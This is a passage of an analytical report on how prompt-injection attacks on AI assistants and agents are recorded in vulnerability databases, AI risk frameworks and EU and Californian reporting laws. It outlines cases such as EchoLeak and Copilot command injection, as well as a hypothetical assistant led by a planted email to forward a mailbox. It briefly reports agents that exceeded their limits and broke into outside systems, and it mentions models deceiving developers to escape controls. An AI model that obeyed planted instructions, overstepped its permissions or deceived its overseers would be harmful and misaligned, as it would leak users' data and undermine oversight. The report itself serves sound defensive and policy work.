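The experiments narrow the possible reasons for the small number of known victims. New models resist many published attacks, which gives some support to OWASP's "defense effect". But an attacker with 200 attempts could still defeat Opus 4.6 in more than half of the computer-use tests with safeguards on. If many criminals had been making persistent, skilled attempts against agents of that kind, Wang and colleagues' catalogue would probably contain more than two harmful injections. Either few criminals made such attempts, their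 targets allowed fewer attempts than the tests did, or most of the victims remain unknown. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because the experimenter decides how many attempts to make.

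## Software security schemes applied to prompt injection

Software vendors and their customers use three linked schemes to track security flaws. A CVE number identifies a flaw, a CWE code gives its type, and a CVSS score rates its severity. Vendors have used all three for prompt injection, but each record covers one attack route through one product. A record can omit that the flaw involves a language model, and it has no field for how readily the model follows planted instructions.

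The schemes work best when five assumptions hold:

1. The flaw sits in identifiable code, in versions that the vendor can list.
2. An attack that works once will work again under the same conditions.
3. A patch ends the problem.
4. The attacker crosses a defined boundary, such as a login or the limits of an account.
5. Severity belongs to the component and doesn't depend on how a customer has deployed it.

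An SQL injection flaw in a widely sold web-shop program fits all five fairly well, but prompt injection fits some much better than others.

### What a CVE record requires

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. Many are software vendors, which usually get the first chance to assign numbers for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one, so a vulnerability need not involve a faulty line of code or an attack that works every time. It must still have a security impact, so merely getting a chatbot to talk like a pirate would not qualify.

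A published CVE record must contain a product, a version, a problem type, a description and a reference, according to the CVE Program's documentation of the format. The version is difficult to fill in for some flaws. Microsoft could give an ordinary range for the GitHub Copilot flaw, and the record, as republished in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), covers Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Microsoft entered a dash for EchoLeak, which affected a service on the company's own servers.

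Amazon Web Services (AWS) found another solution for a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding service. The record, in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers the service before 30 October 2026 when its agents run certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. It uses a date instead of a version number and includes the choice of model as a condition, so the first assumption has turned out to be flexible.

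It is less clear how many numbers to assign when several applications share a model. Version 4.0 of the rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, required a single number for products that are vulnerable because they share the same code, and recommended separate numbers otherwise. If ten applications follow the same injected instruction, they would get one number if the flaw is in the model, or ten if it is in each application's design. A CVE working group on AI has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group believes that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which would favour assigning ten numbers.

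The rules also give vendors some grounds for not assigning a CVE number. An authority may decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting is not a vulnerability. It should not normally assign a number when the risk comes from a well-documented change that an authorised user made. These rules might help explain why the three coding agents that leaked credentials reportedly received no CVE numbers. Anthropic now warns users to run its tool only on trusted pull requests, and some projects were exposed because they had overridden a GitHub default. The rules fit GitHub's own agent less well, because Guan had to get past its built-in protections.

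### What "fixed" means

Microsoft marked both Copilot flaws as having an official fix. Each fix closed the route that researchers had reported, but the model could still follow planted instructions. The third assumption therefore holds for an individual route but not for the underlying weakness.

In October 2025 Microsoft published two more information disclosure flaws, one in Word's Copilot and one in Copilot Chat. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) give them the same score as EchoLeak. The one-sentence descriptions mention only "command injection", so it's unclear how closely the attacks resembled EchoLeak.

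The CVE rules encourage this kind of division. An authority deciding whether vulnerabilities are separate should consider whether the vendor could fix each one independently. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination count as one. EchoLeak got past several defences but received one CVE number, while the GitHub Copilot attack and a later bypass of its fix received two. The number of CVEs therefore depends on how vendors divide up their repairs, and a single model susceptible to prompt injection could lead to many records or none.

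Another rule makes it harder to record the weakness of the model itself. Under this rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or protection should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. EchoLeak received a CVE number for the data leak. Its email also evaded Microsoft's injection classifier, but that alone would probably not have qualified. If a researcher finds a new wording that fools a model but has no way to do damage with it, the discovery will probably go unrecorded.

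These schemes can also produce odd results for hosted services once a flaw is fixed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities, according to GCVE (2025). Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer 18 months earlier. Such forecasts are useful for installed software, because many machines remain unpatched for years, but the EchoLeak estimate could at most predict attempts to exploit a flaw that no longer existed.

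### CWE-1427 and the older codes

Prompt injection has had its own CWE code, *CWE-1427*, since 19 November 2024. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian had proposed it that June. The code is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" and applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". MITRE, which maintains CWE, files it as a subtype of CWE-77, command injection. A related code, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check what a generative model produces.

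Microsoft did not use the new code, CWE-1427, for either Copilot flaw, although the code had existed for more than six months. EchoLeak was classified as CWE-77 when Microsoft published it, according to its change history (Genevois Informatique, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The code was later changed to the more general CWE-74, "injection". Other vendors have used CWE-1427, sometimes alongside an older code. GitLab used it for an attack that could steal the contents of a private issue (GCVE, *CWE 1427*). The Eclipse Foundation gave two codes to a flaw in its code editor Theia that let a malicious project replace the AI's system instructions (GCVE, *Common Weakness Enumeration*).

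| Flaw | CWE code |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | CWE-77 at first, now CWE-74 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | CWE-77 |
| Word Copilot and Copilot Chat, October 2025 | CWE-77 |
| GitLab, February 2025 | CWE-1427 |
| Eclipse Theia | CWE-829 (including functions from an untrusted source) and CWE-1427 |
| Kiro Web, November 2026 | CWE-78 (operating system command injection) and CWE-1427 |

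The older codes, CWE-77 and CWE-74, describe the last steps of these attacks reasonably well. The GitHub Copilot attack ended with a command running on the developer's computer, and EchoLeak ended with a browser loading an image from a link the model had written. But both codes refer to "special elements" that a program should have neutralised, such as the apostrophe in an SQL query. A planted sentence in plain English may contain none, so the codes describe the cause of these attacks less well.

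Singh and colleagues combine the two approaches by matching prompt injection to CWE-1427 and to four classic codes, those for cross-site scripting, SQL injection, code injection (CWE-94) and command injection. The classic codes work well when the model passes an attacker's text to a browser, database or interpreter that handles it unsafely. None of them fits the staff picnic example, because the assistant only sends an email.

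CWE-1427 fits some attacks only loosely. MITRE advises that a different code may be needed when an application builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Jailbreaking may also need a different code. These distinctions make sense if the aim is to name the developer's mistake, because trusting the wrong source is a different mistake from badly combining trusted and untrusted text. But a count of prompt injections based on CWE-1427 may leave out indirect injections, the attacks that matter most for agents.

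MITRE's advice on prevention also borrows heavily from guidance on older flaws. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective and gives the example of a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The program can reject any input that doesn't look like a CWE number. An email assistant can't filter its input this way, because emails have no fixed form.

In another example, a joke-telling agent has a secret in its system prompt. MITRE recommends telling the model never to repeat it, which according to the entry leaves the risk "significantly mitigated", but a similar instruction eventually failed in experiments by Deep and colleagues. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is much safer. It advises developers to run each test several times and to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, so the second assumption, that an attack reproduces reliably,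 no longer holds even within CWE.

### What advisories for LLM packages leave out

Open-source projects often announce flaws through GitHub Security Advisories, which include a CWE code. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 that affected 133 software packages.

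Advisories have fields for the package, its versions, the severity and the type of weakness, but none for whether a language model is involved. The team had to read each package's documentation to find out. It judged that 84 packages existed mainly to run or coordinate language models and that 16 others often supported such systems. The remaining 33 packages, which accounted for 35 of the advisories, had little to do with language models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents for a similar task, picking out the relevant records from the CVE list.

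The most common weaknesses were familiar ones:

| Weakness | Advisories out of 295 |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Unsafe loading of stored data (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |

Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of new types of weakness in the code of LLM software and concluded that it has inherited old ones. This is good evidence that conventional flaws remain common in such software, but weaker evidence that prompt injection is one of them, because the people writing the advisories chose the weakness codes. An advisory system built around package versions will also attract reports of flaws that a new version can fix.

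Two members of the team then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories from the relevant packages, using the 2025 OWASP list and allowing several labels for each. Supply chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. The labellers' agreement before discussion was good (kappa 0.76). They found more than one risk in 37 advisories. In one typical sequence, an attacker's text influences the arguments that a model passes to a tool, the application fails to check them, and the tool runs them as a command.

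A count of prompt injections depends heavily on the labelling rules. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, ten also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency and seven involved both, so at least 13 had a second label. If each advisory could have only one label, the same flaws could produce a count anywhere from 18 down to five or fewer.

Searching by CWE code would have found few of these cases. Shifat and colleagues list every combination of an OWASP risk and a CWE code that occurred at least four times. The list pairs prompt injection with command injection (five times) and cross-site scripting (four times), but not with CWE-1427, the code designed for prompt injection. At most three of the 18 advisories can therefore have carried that code, even though it was available throughout the period.

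### Scoring one injection in two deployments

Microsoft scored both Copilot flaws with version 3.1 of CVSS, which has eight basic fields. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, three describe the damage, and one records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's own area of authority. For damage that does not spread, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, give the formulas:

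**exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction**

**impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))**

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

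Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to find recent invoices and send them to an outside address. In one deployment, an office worker pastes the email into a chatbot that has no tools and displays only plain text. In another, the worker asks an assistant with access to the mailbox and the web to summarise the morning's mail.

| Field | Chatbot without tools | Assistant with mail and web access |
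|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the text arrives by email | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low: no special conditions | Low |
| Privileges required | None: anyone can send an email | None |
| User interaction | Required: the worker pastes the text | Required: the worker asks for a summary |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | None: it has no private data to send | High: the invoices leave the company |
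| Integrity | Low: the summary may be false | Low: an unauthorised email goes out |
| Availability | None | None |
| **Base score** | **4.3 (medium)** | **7.1 (high)** |

The exploitability in both cases is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. The impact is 1.41 for the chatbot and 4.22 for the assistant. If the assistant could also alter and delete everything in the mailbox, all three losses would be high and the score would rise to 8.8, though the email and the model could be the same in every case.

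The fifth assumption therefore fails for the model, but it can hold for a finished product. Microsoft decides what Microsoft 365 Copilot can read and where it can send data, so one score can describe a realistic worst case for most customers. With an agent framework, each customer connects its own tools, so one score would be too high for some customers or too low for others.

CVSS has optional fields that let an organisation adjust a base score to its own circumstances. The CVE Program also recommends recording relevant configurations and deployment requirements. Both help, but the organisation still has to know which tools its agent can use and rescore the flaw whenever it adds a tool.

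The attack complexity field is also a crude measure of reliability. It has only two values, low and high, but an injection's success rate can be anywhere from zero to 100%. Brodt and colleagues list this variability as a difference from SQL and command injection, whose outcomes are deterministic. If a scorer rated the attack's complexity as high because the assistant is unpredictable, the attack's score would fall from 7.1 to 5.9, whether it worked once in 50 attempts or once in 50,000.

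Vendors have little guidance on how to rate attack complexity. GitLab rated the complexity of its 2025 prompt injection flaw as high. In October 2026, it rated another flaw under CWE-1427 as low complexity, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The two attacks may well have differed in difficulty, but the rating also affects the severity score. With its other fields unchanged, the October flaw scores 7.3 with low complexity and 6.4 with high.

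### Disagreement over the official scores

EchoLeak has official severity scores of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The two organizations agreed on all four exploitability fields and on a high loss of confidentiality, but disagreed on two other fields.

Microsoft decided that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the NVD decided that it did not. Their disagreement concerns the fourth assumption, about boundaries. In a conventional attack, a program might break out of a restricted area and read another user's files. In EchoLeak, Copilot already had permission to read the employee's documents. If the boundary surrounds Copilot and everything it may read, the attack stayed inside it until the data left. If the documents fall under a separate authority, the attack crossed a boundary before then. Either view is defensible,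 and the choice between them changes the score by 1.1 points. The other 0.7 comes from integrity, where Microsoft recorded a low loss and the NVD recorded none.

The scorers agreed on a third field that is also open to question. Both entered "none" for user interaction, although the attack needed an employee to ask Copilot something. Changing that field lowers both scores:

| Scorer's other choices | No user interaction | User interaction required |
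|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9.3 (critical) | 8.2 (high) |
| NVD | 7.5 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |

The same well-documented attack can therefore be rated critical, high or medium. A company that fixes critical flaws first would treat it differently depending on whose score it used, although in this case customers had nothing to fix.

Only Microsoft scored the GitHub Copilot flaw, giving it 7.8. It rated the attack vector as local, which CVSS uses for attacks that rely on a user opening a malicious file. In November 2025, Microsoft published another command injection flaw, in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code, and scored it 8.8. STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025) lists the same CVSS ratings as for the earlier flaw, except that the attack vector is network. Microsoft's short descriptions do not explain the difference. A network rating would have been reasonable for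 the August flaw too, since that attack could also start from a web page.

### Four failures with the same 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied CVSS to a model of a healthcare assistant. They broke each attack into steps, matched most steps to comparable CVEs and took the exploitability values from those. They used the value for the easiest option where an attacker had several, and the value for the harder step where one had to follow another. They then added an impact value that depended on the attacker's goal.

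For an attacker who wants to interfere with medical procedures, the results were:

| Failure | What the attacker does | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Steers the model with planted or typed instructions | 7.5 |
| Session mismanagement | Takes over another user's session with the model | 7.5 |
| Orchestration errors | Inserts or misdirects tasks in the software that coordinates the assistant | 7.5 |
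| Model tampering | Corrupts, replaces or copies the model | 7.5 |
| Interception of web traffic | Reads or changes messages on their way to the application | 5.9 |

These failures need different fixes. A filter for planted instructions, for example, would not correct poor session handling or reveal that someone had replaced the model. Yet across the study's three goals, 13 of 15 types of attack scored 7.5. Altering medical advice, leaking patient records and blocking access to them could all receive the same score because CVSS gives equal weight to integrity, confidentiality and availability.

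Part of the clustering comes from the study's design, as Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge. They considered network attacks that needed no privileges, and they gave every attack with the same goal the same impact. Conventional flaws with those properties would also score 7.5, as EchoLeak did in the NVD's assessment. The table is therefore weak evidence that CVSS treats AI systems worse than other software. But Nagaraja and Bahsi also point out that version 3.1 cannot directly represent some behaviour of LLM services, such as agents that call each other in endless loops. Scorers have to approximate it with the existing fields, which makes different attacks look more alike.

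They consider changes in the score more informative than the score itself. Putting outside text in marked fields and cleaning up unusual characters raised the attack complexity of prompt injection to high and lowered its score to 5.9. Securing all the channels an attacker could use to reach the model lowered the score to 5.3. Adding human approval as well kept the score at 5.3, because the formula counts only the hardest step.

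A team can use these calculations to see where another defence would not change the score, but not to measure how well a defence works. Once attack complexity is rated high, a stronger filter cannot raise it further. Deep and colleagues found large differences in how long such defences last, but CVSS would score two of them the same if both counted as making an attack complex. CVSS 4.0 has more detailed fields, and Nagaraja and Bahsi expect it to suit LLM systems better, but they did not test it.

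### What survives of the criticism

Software security schemes do have a place for prompt injection. CWE-1427 covers it, the definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include it, and the best-known attacks on Microsoft's products received CVE numbers. AWS was able to describe a flaw that depended on the choice of model, even though the affected service had no version numbers. The older codes also direct developers to real mistakes, such as letting a browser load an image from an untrusted answer.

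The criticism is stronger when applied to what people can learn from the records. In November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427* listed only 17 CVEs with the dedicated code. At least one seems to be a mistake, since it describes an installer for building-control software that loads the wrong file. Wang and colleagues found 76 demonstrated prompt injections on shipped products. Some have CVEs under older codes and others have none, so a search for CWE-1427 would greatly undercount even the publicly known attacks.

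Vendors could classify these attacks better with little effort by adding CWE-1427 as a second code whenever planted text starts an attack, as the Eclipse Foundation and AWS did. MITRE would have to clarify that the code covers indirect injection. Vendors could also correct old records, since the code for EchoLeak has already changed once.

Better codes would not change what "fixed" means or make a severity score apply to every deployment. A customer can rely on a CVE record to learn that a vendor has closed a particular attack route. To judge the remaining risk, the customer also needs to know how often the current model follows planted instructions and what its tools would let an attacker do.

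## AI risk frameworks and reporting laws applied to prompt injection

Governments and security organisations have also written frameworks specifically for AI, and most of them name prompt injection. Some classify attack techniques, while others classify weaknesses in applications, harms, or tasks for managers. A single attack can fall under all of these, so totals from different frameworks aren't comparable. Reporting laws do little to make up for this, because they mostly apply once someone has lost data or been harmed. In the EU, an injection that leaked an office worker's mailbox would usually require a report under data-protection law and might require another under product-security law, but neither law would require a report if the application had blocked the injection.

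### One leaked mailbox in several frameworks

If a stranger's message makes the email assistant forward a worker's entire mailbox to an outside address, MITRE ATLAS classifies the attack under the technique *LLM Prompt Injection*. This technique covers direct and indirect injection, as well as text triggered by a later user action or system event. MITRE describes an injection as a possible foothold for further steps, so a full account of the leak would list the theft separately. MITRE also maintains CWE, which serves a different purpose and classifies prompt injection as a type of weakness.

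The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own catalogue of techniques, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which groups attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants to damage. It lists indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy. Direct attacks also appear under misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may produce.

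Vassilev and colleagues classify an injected instruction to forward a user's emails to the attacker as a privacy compromise, and an instruction to send similar malicious emails to all the user's contacts as an integrity attack. One message could contain both instructions. If ten such messages leaked mail and four of them also spread, a count by goal would show ten privacy attacks and four integrity attacks, or 14 entries for ten messages. The taxonomy repeats entries on purpose because one technique can serve several goals, and the overlap misleads only people who add up the categories. The taxonomy also leaves out failures without an attacker, such as an agent that deletes the wrong database, so it can't provide the total needed to calculate injection's share of all incidents.

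The 2025 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications treats prompt injection as a vulnerability, so by that definition the assistant was vulnerable before the stranger wrote. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 contributors. According to a summary by the security company Aikido, the first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which malicious text changes an agent's objective or decisions. Indirect injection is one way to do this, so the list treats it as a cause within a broader category. OWASP's announcement also highlighted tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. Judging by their titles, the leak fits both, since the assistant used its mail tool with the worker's permissions.

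The 2026 edition of the LLM list links its risks to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agent list (OWASP, 2026). These links help people find related entries, but they don't determine which entry an event should be counted under.

The MIT taxonomy sorts risks mainly by area of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the taxonomy's database sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The leaked mailbox belongs under privacy and security. A second classification, which the AI Incident Database also uses, records who or what was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

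Prompt injection makes the first two of those questions hard to answer, because a cataloguer could record either an intentional act by a human, the stranger, or an unintentional act by an AI, the assistant. The MIT AI Risk Repository tags about half of all recorded incidents as intentional, and a prompt injection incident could reasonably go in either half.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), its profile for generative AI, lists 12 risks, some named for their outcome and others for their source or what they threaten. NIST puts prompt injection under information security, because generative AI gives attackers more to attack. A prompt injection that leaks personal information also matches data privacy, which includes unauthorised disclosure. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the 12 risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and risks to society, with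 information security under misuse and data privacy under all three.

The profile applies an older and more general framework, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It is voluntary and lists tasks for organisations under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. For generative AI, NIST suggests that organisations evaluate the robustness of safety measures before and after release, plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and review how they responded to an incident. A manager following the framework after the leak would review the organisation's response but would have no category for recording the event.

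All these entries for the leaked mailbox are correct:

| Document | What its entries are | Where the leak belongs |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | LLM prompt injection, indirect |
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Attack techniques, grouped by the attacker's goal | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy |
| OWASP list for LLM applications | Weaknesses | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure |
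| OWASP list for agents | Ways to subvert an agent | Agent goal hijack, and possibly two others |
| MIT taxonomy | Harms, with a separate record of causes | Privacy and security |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Risks, each with suggested actions | Information security; data privacy |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Management tasks | No category; the leak calls for a review |

Insurers face a similar classification problem. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements and filings. They note that the same loss could be a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime. Coverage under a cyber policy may depend on whether an injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". If a stranger's email injects instructions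 into an assistant, an insurer could accept the facts but still dispute the claim, because the stranger never logged in and the assistant had permission to read the mailbox.

### Safety reports and security reports

Safety reports start from the harm and describe what the AI system did, to whom and how badly, while security reports start from the attack and identify the attacker, the weakness used and what the attacker gained access to. Pustozerova and colleagues add that security reporting outside AI assumes that an attacker exploits a flaw, the system's operator is the victim, and a patch makes the system safer.

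An agent hijacked by prompt injection fits that arrangement badly, because the victim is often the user, who may be a customer of the operator, and a patch may block only one route of attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that hijacking an agent can lead to "security or safety violations".

The leaked mailbox could therefore produce two accurate reports that seem to describe different events. The safety report might describe an assistant that sent private mail to a stranger although nobody had asked it to, which sounds like a malfunction. The security report might describe a disclosure flaw the vendor has since repaired, without mentioning the worker. A catalogue that included both reports could count the event twice. A catalogue that included only safety reports might list it as an accident, so people searching for prompt injection would not find it.

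Whether an event counts as a security incident can depend on who gave the instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user. This is a security incident only under some assumptions about who might attack. In the transfer relayed by Grok, it was unclear who gave the instruction, because the order came from the right account but a stranger had prompted it.

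Agents can also be the attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and broke into outside systems. These are safety incidents for the company that ran the agents and ordinary security incidents for the companies they broke into. With prompt injection, the same company can have both kinds of incident, because its agent is first attacked and then causes harm.

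### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

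Pustozerova and colleagues stress that this duty applies only when harm occurs, not whenever a system is compromised. An attacker could take full control of a high-risk agent, and the provider would have nothing to report unless one of the listed harms followed. EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot flaw fall outside Article 73 for this reason. A leaked mailbox comes closest to meeting the provision on fundamental rights, since EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Even then, a lawyer could argue that the thief violated the worker's rights but the provider breached no obligation.

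According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the reporting duty in Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so it is unclear whether the reporting duty will have much practical effect before December 2027.

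Even after that, an ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk, though the same software might be if a company used it to screen job applicants. The MIT AI Risk Repository estimates that 26% of the incidents in its data involve systems that would be high-risk under the Act, and another 5% involve systems the Act would prohibit. If the estimate is right, about three-quarters of recorded incidents involve systems outside the scope of Article 73, regardless of how much harm the incidents caused.

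The recipient of a required report can depend on who made the underlying model. If the same company built both the model and the system, it reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. Reports of identical leaks from two assistants could therefore go to different regulators.

The Act also requires logs, which might show that an injection caused a leak. Under the postponed requirements, companies must keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls or changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually. Organisations in IBM's 2026 survey took about six months on average to identify a breach, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could easily delete the injected text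 before anyone looked for it.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code's ninth commitment the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

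Under that commitment, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Because it includes cybersecurity breaches, the code is closer to security reporting than Article 73 is. But it is aimed mainly at breaches such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An injection in one customer's assistant leaves the weights untouched, and the model's maker may not hear of it, especially if another company built the assistant.

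### Product security and data protection

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, is the closest of these laws to a security reporting scheme. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. All reports go through one platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

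The law defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" fits a model that follows planted text fairly well, so a manufacturer could not easily argue that an injection falls outside the definition on the grounds that the model worked as designed. A vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers who test a product on their own accounts do not meet that condition, so most of the demonstrated attacks in public catalogues would not have triggered the reporting duty.

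The law covers products, including the remote services they need to work, but generally not services that customers use only through a browser. Many AI assistants are sold in both forms, so the same injection may be reportable if it affects the installed program but not if it affects the website.

Data-protection law sets a lower threshold for reporting the leaked mailbox. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The cause makes no difference. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, here the worker's employer, must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high,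 the employer must also tell the people concerned. A vendor that handles the mail on the employer's behalf must inform the employer without undue delay.

A mailbox almost always contains personal data, so an employer that knew of the leak would normally have to report it. A stolen product design with no personal data would not count, however valuable. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting notifications to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Many mailbox leaks would also meet the high-risk threshold, because mail often includes bank details, medical appointments or private disputes.

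These notifications add little to public knowledge of prompt injection. The employer must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the response, but the GDPR does not specifically require it to say whether a language model was involved. Authorities rarely publish individual notifications, and leaks that employers never notice go unreported.

### California's law on frontier AI

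California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

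A leaked mailbox falls far below the law's thresholds. The law covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A prompt injection does not qualify in itself, but one that made an agent attack a power grid, for example, could.

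### Two events under each rule

In both test events, the assistant is an office product installed in the EU, and its use is not high-risk. In the first, a stranger's message makes the assistant forward the mailbox, which contains customers' personal data. In the second, the model outputs the same forwarding command in response to the same message, but the application blocks the email and nothing leaves the company.

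| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Leaked mailbox | Blocked injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | No; arguable if the system were high-risk | No |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Maker of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Probably not | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, to a national response team and ENISA | Yes, once it has reliable evidence of exploitation | No, but it may report voluntarily |
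| GDPR | Employer, to the data-protection authority | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | No | No |

The leak can trigger two mandatory reports to different authorities. The employer would report the lost data, and the manufacturer would report the exploited vulnerability. This is another case of the division between safety and security reporting, which separates the attack from most of its consequences. Neither authority will have a full account of the event unless they compare reports.

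None of the rules requires a report on the blocked injection, although it differs from the leak only in how the application responded. This is reasonable because a large email provider might block thousands of injections a day, and a separate report on each would overwhelm any regulator. But without the number of blocked attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate from the mandatory reports.

In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 requires airlines, pilots and others to report certain events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI because the regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects people who report from punishment. The analogy is limited because attackers can try thousands of prompt injections a day to see which one works, and aviation has no equivalent.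 Periodic totals of attempts and successes would therefore be more practical for prompt injection than individual reports.

### What broad frameworks are for

Critics often complain that there are too many AI risk frameworks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the guidance fragmented and finds that ATLAS and the OWASP list for LLM applications give limited coverage to agents and to the connection between attacks and harmful content. Cisco proposes a single structure instead. Its criticism about agents is weaker now that OWASP has a separate list for them. A single structure would save companies from translating between several, but anyone who used it to count events would still have to decide whether to count techniques, weaknesses or harms.

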